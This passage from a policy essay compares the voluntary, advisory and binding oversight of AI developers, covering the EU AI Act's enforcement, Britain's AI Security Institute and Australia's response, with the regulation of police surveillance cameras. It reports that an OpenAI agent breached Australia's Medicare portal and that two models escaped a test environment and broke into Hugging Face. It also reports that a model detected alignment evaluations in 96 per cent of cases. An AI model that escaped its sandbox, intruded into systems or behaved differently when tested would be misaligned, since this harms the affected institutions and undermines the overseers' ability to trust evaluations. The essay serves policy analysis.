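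Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said disclosure of the Medicare breach had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised. Albanese considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

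OpenAI may not be to blame for the whole delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra as well. OpenAI has also been fairly open about its agents' failures. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This public list helps researchers studying how agents fail, but it is much less useful to an official who needs to fix a security hole in a government website before something else gets through it.

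The breach also exposes a weakness in scoring companies by their documents. OpenAI was one of only two companies to get the White House point for sharing information with government, because it had an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. It deserved the point, but that agreement didn't help the Australian government. An Australian commissioner with purely advisory powers couldn't have helped much either, because the commissioner could have criticised OpenAI's disclosure only after learning that there was something to disclose.

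Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that by November the Australian government was planning a crackdown on AI. Similarly, complaints about Project Champion's cameras in Birmingham in 2010 gave ministers a reason to write a code. The British ministers, though, settled for a code without penalties.

### The European Union's code

Signing the EU's code for AI developers is voluntary, but binding law backs it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those with the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua's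 *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)).

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can meet broad legal duties, such as the duty to deal with loss of human control. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show the European Commission, the EU's executive, that they are meeting their legal duties. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance another way.

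Most of the leading Western developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The main Chinese developers were also missing from the first list of signatories. More than 180 signatories have joined a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, and that figure is easy to mistake for support for this code.

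Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is less of a problem than a refusal to join the White House commitments would have been. A company that stayed out of those commitments had no obligations under them. Meta still has all its obligations and has lost only a convenient way of proving compliance.

The duties had been binding for a year when the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to fix problems, impose fines, and require a company to take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €50 billion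 could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

These steps resemble the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite described, and the AI Office started near the bottom. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. It expected them to have worked out whether their models fell under the rules, prepared their documentation, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. It also asked companies with the most advanced models about their additional duties.

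Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, found the earlier supervision "very cooperative". The requests changed the tone but were not a punishment. An AI provider that ignores the AI Office, or sends it misleading answers, risks a fine, whereas councils could ignore the Commissioner's questionnaire about their cameras without penalty, as most did in 2022.

The AI Office has also opened other sources of information, including tools for whistleblowers and public complaints, and a channel for firms that build on someone else's model. It may need them, because in July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a corporate blog post" and called on the AI Office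 to use its powers more actively. At that point, the office could not enforce anything for another few days or weeks.

Staffing is the obvious weak point. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is twelve times as many as Tony Porter had for surveillance cameras, and the unit has far fewer organisations to watch. But those organisations include some of the richest companies in the world, and the evaluators have to understand systems that change every few months.

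The rest of the Act is further behind, which shows that binding rules can be as slow to arrive as revisions to an advisory code. The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those inside regulated products until August 2028. National regulators will do much of the work of applying these rules, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact was.

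### Britain's position

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's powers over AI developers. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models by agreement with the companies that make them, sometimes before release. The institute has no statutory power to demand access to a model, delay a launch or make a developer fix a fault.

The access is still valuable because it produced a finding that outsiders could not have learned from a safety policy or a press release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of test cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model can detect when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

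The institute therefore has the same legal weakness as the Surveillance Camera Commissioner but a much stronger practical position, because developers want to work with its technical staff and companies benefit when a government laboratory finds a flaw before the public does. The Commissioner could offer police forces little beyond advice and a certificate. Still, the institute depends on each company's continued goodwill, and the Commissioner's office lost such goodwill after two surveys with perfect response rates.

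In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a speech on 30 November, published by his office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

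There is a reasonable case for this order. The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, and a British law might have little power over them. A shared set of principles could also save companies from answering the same questions in a different form for every government. It might have given Australia a right to hear about the Medicare portal incident in June.

The case against another international agreement is that countries have been agreeing on principles for some time. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and co-hosted the one in Seoul, where companies made promises that eight of them had not kept by METR's count. Another agreement would add more if it named somebody who could check that companies kept their promises. Britain also does not have to choose between an agreement and a law, since Parliament could give the AI Security Institute a right to information while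 diplomats negotiate. The government has accepted that reasoning for police facial recognition, which it plans to put under a binding code and a body that can enforce it, but not yet for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

### How developers differ from police forces

The evidence about police and councils applies only imperfectly to AI developers. Some differences between the groups make a voluntary code more likely to work, and others make it less likely.

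| | Police forces in England and Wales | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 43 territorial forces | 16 signed the White House commitments and 20 the Seoul ones |
| Speed | Forces adopt facial recognition over years | New models every few months, with some in use inside the company before release |
| Secrecy | Public bodies, though watchlists and error rates are hard to see | Commercial secrets, and security details that could help thieves |
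| Money | Fixed public budgets | Large revenues, and strong pressure to beat rivals |
| Borders | Cannot leave | Can operate from abroad or withhold a product |

The small number of developers helps an overseer. An AI regulator could get to know each leading developer almost as well as the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner knows his one national police force. It is also easier to see who has broken a promise when only 20 companies have made it. But a government that relies on one or two developers for its own computer systems may be reluctant to punish them, as the House of Lords committee feared would happen with Eurofins in forensic science.

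Speed matters more, because an annual report would arrive after the model it described had gone out of use. Ministers took 17 months to revise the Surveillance Camera Code after the Bridges ruling. Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold about three months after publishing that its research was not yet twice as fast. Brinsa notes that a company may already be using a model internally to help build the next one while the public is still judging the previous generation. An overseer of AI developers needs information as events happen, which neither the Medicare case nor the public part of Anthropic's report supplied.

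Police forces and AI developers keep secrets for different reasons. A police force may not want campaigners to know who is on its watchlist, but it is a public body, and a judge can make it explain itself, as in Cardiff. A developer's secrets are valuable to its rivals and perhaps to foreign spies, which gives it a stronger reason for silence but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when that reason is genuine. An inspector who can see the evidence but must keep it confidential would solve most of this problem. The EU has the power to send one, whereas METR had to be invited.

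AI developers can more easily afford to keep their promises than police forces can, because a safety test that would strain a police budget is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue. Most of the burden on developers comes from delay. In the models of AI races, a team that stops to take precautions may lose the whole prize to one that doesn't, whereas a chief constable has no competitor. Fines should also influence a company more than a police force, since they come out of the company's profits.

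The largest difference is that an AI developer's systems can affect people in other countries. When South Wales Police broke the law, both the officers and the people affected lived in South Wales. OpenAI's agent affected a government across the Pacific that had no prior agreement with the company on what the company should report, or when. The EU deals with this by applying its Act to any developer that offers a model in its market, wherever the developer is based. A developer could respond by keeping its best models out of the EU, as Clearview left Canada, but it would give up some 450 million potential customers. Australia has about 27 million people and Britain about 69 million, so a developer would lose much less by leaving either.
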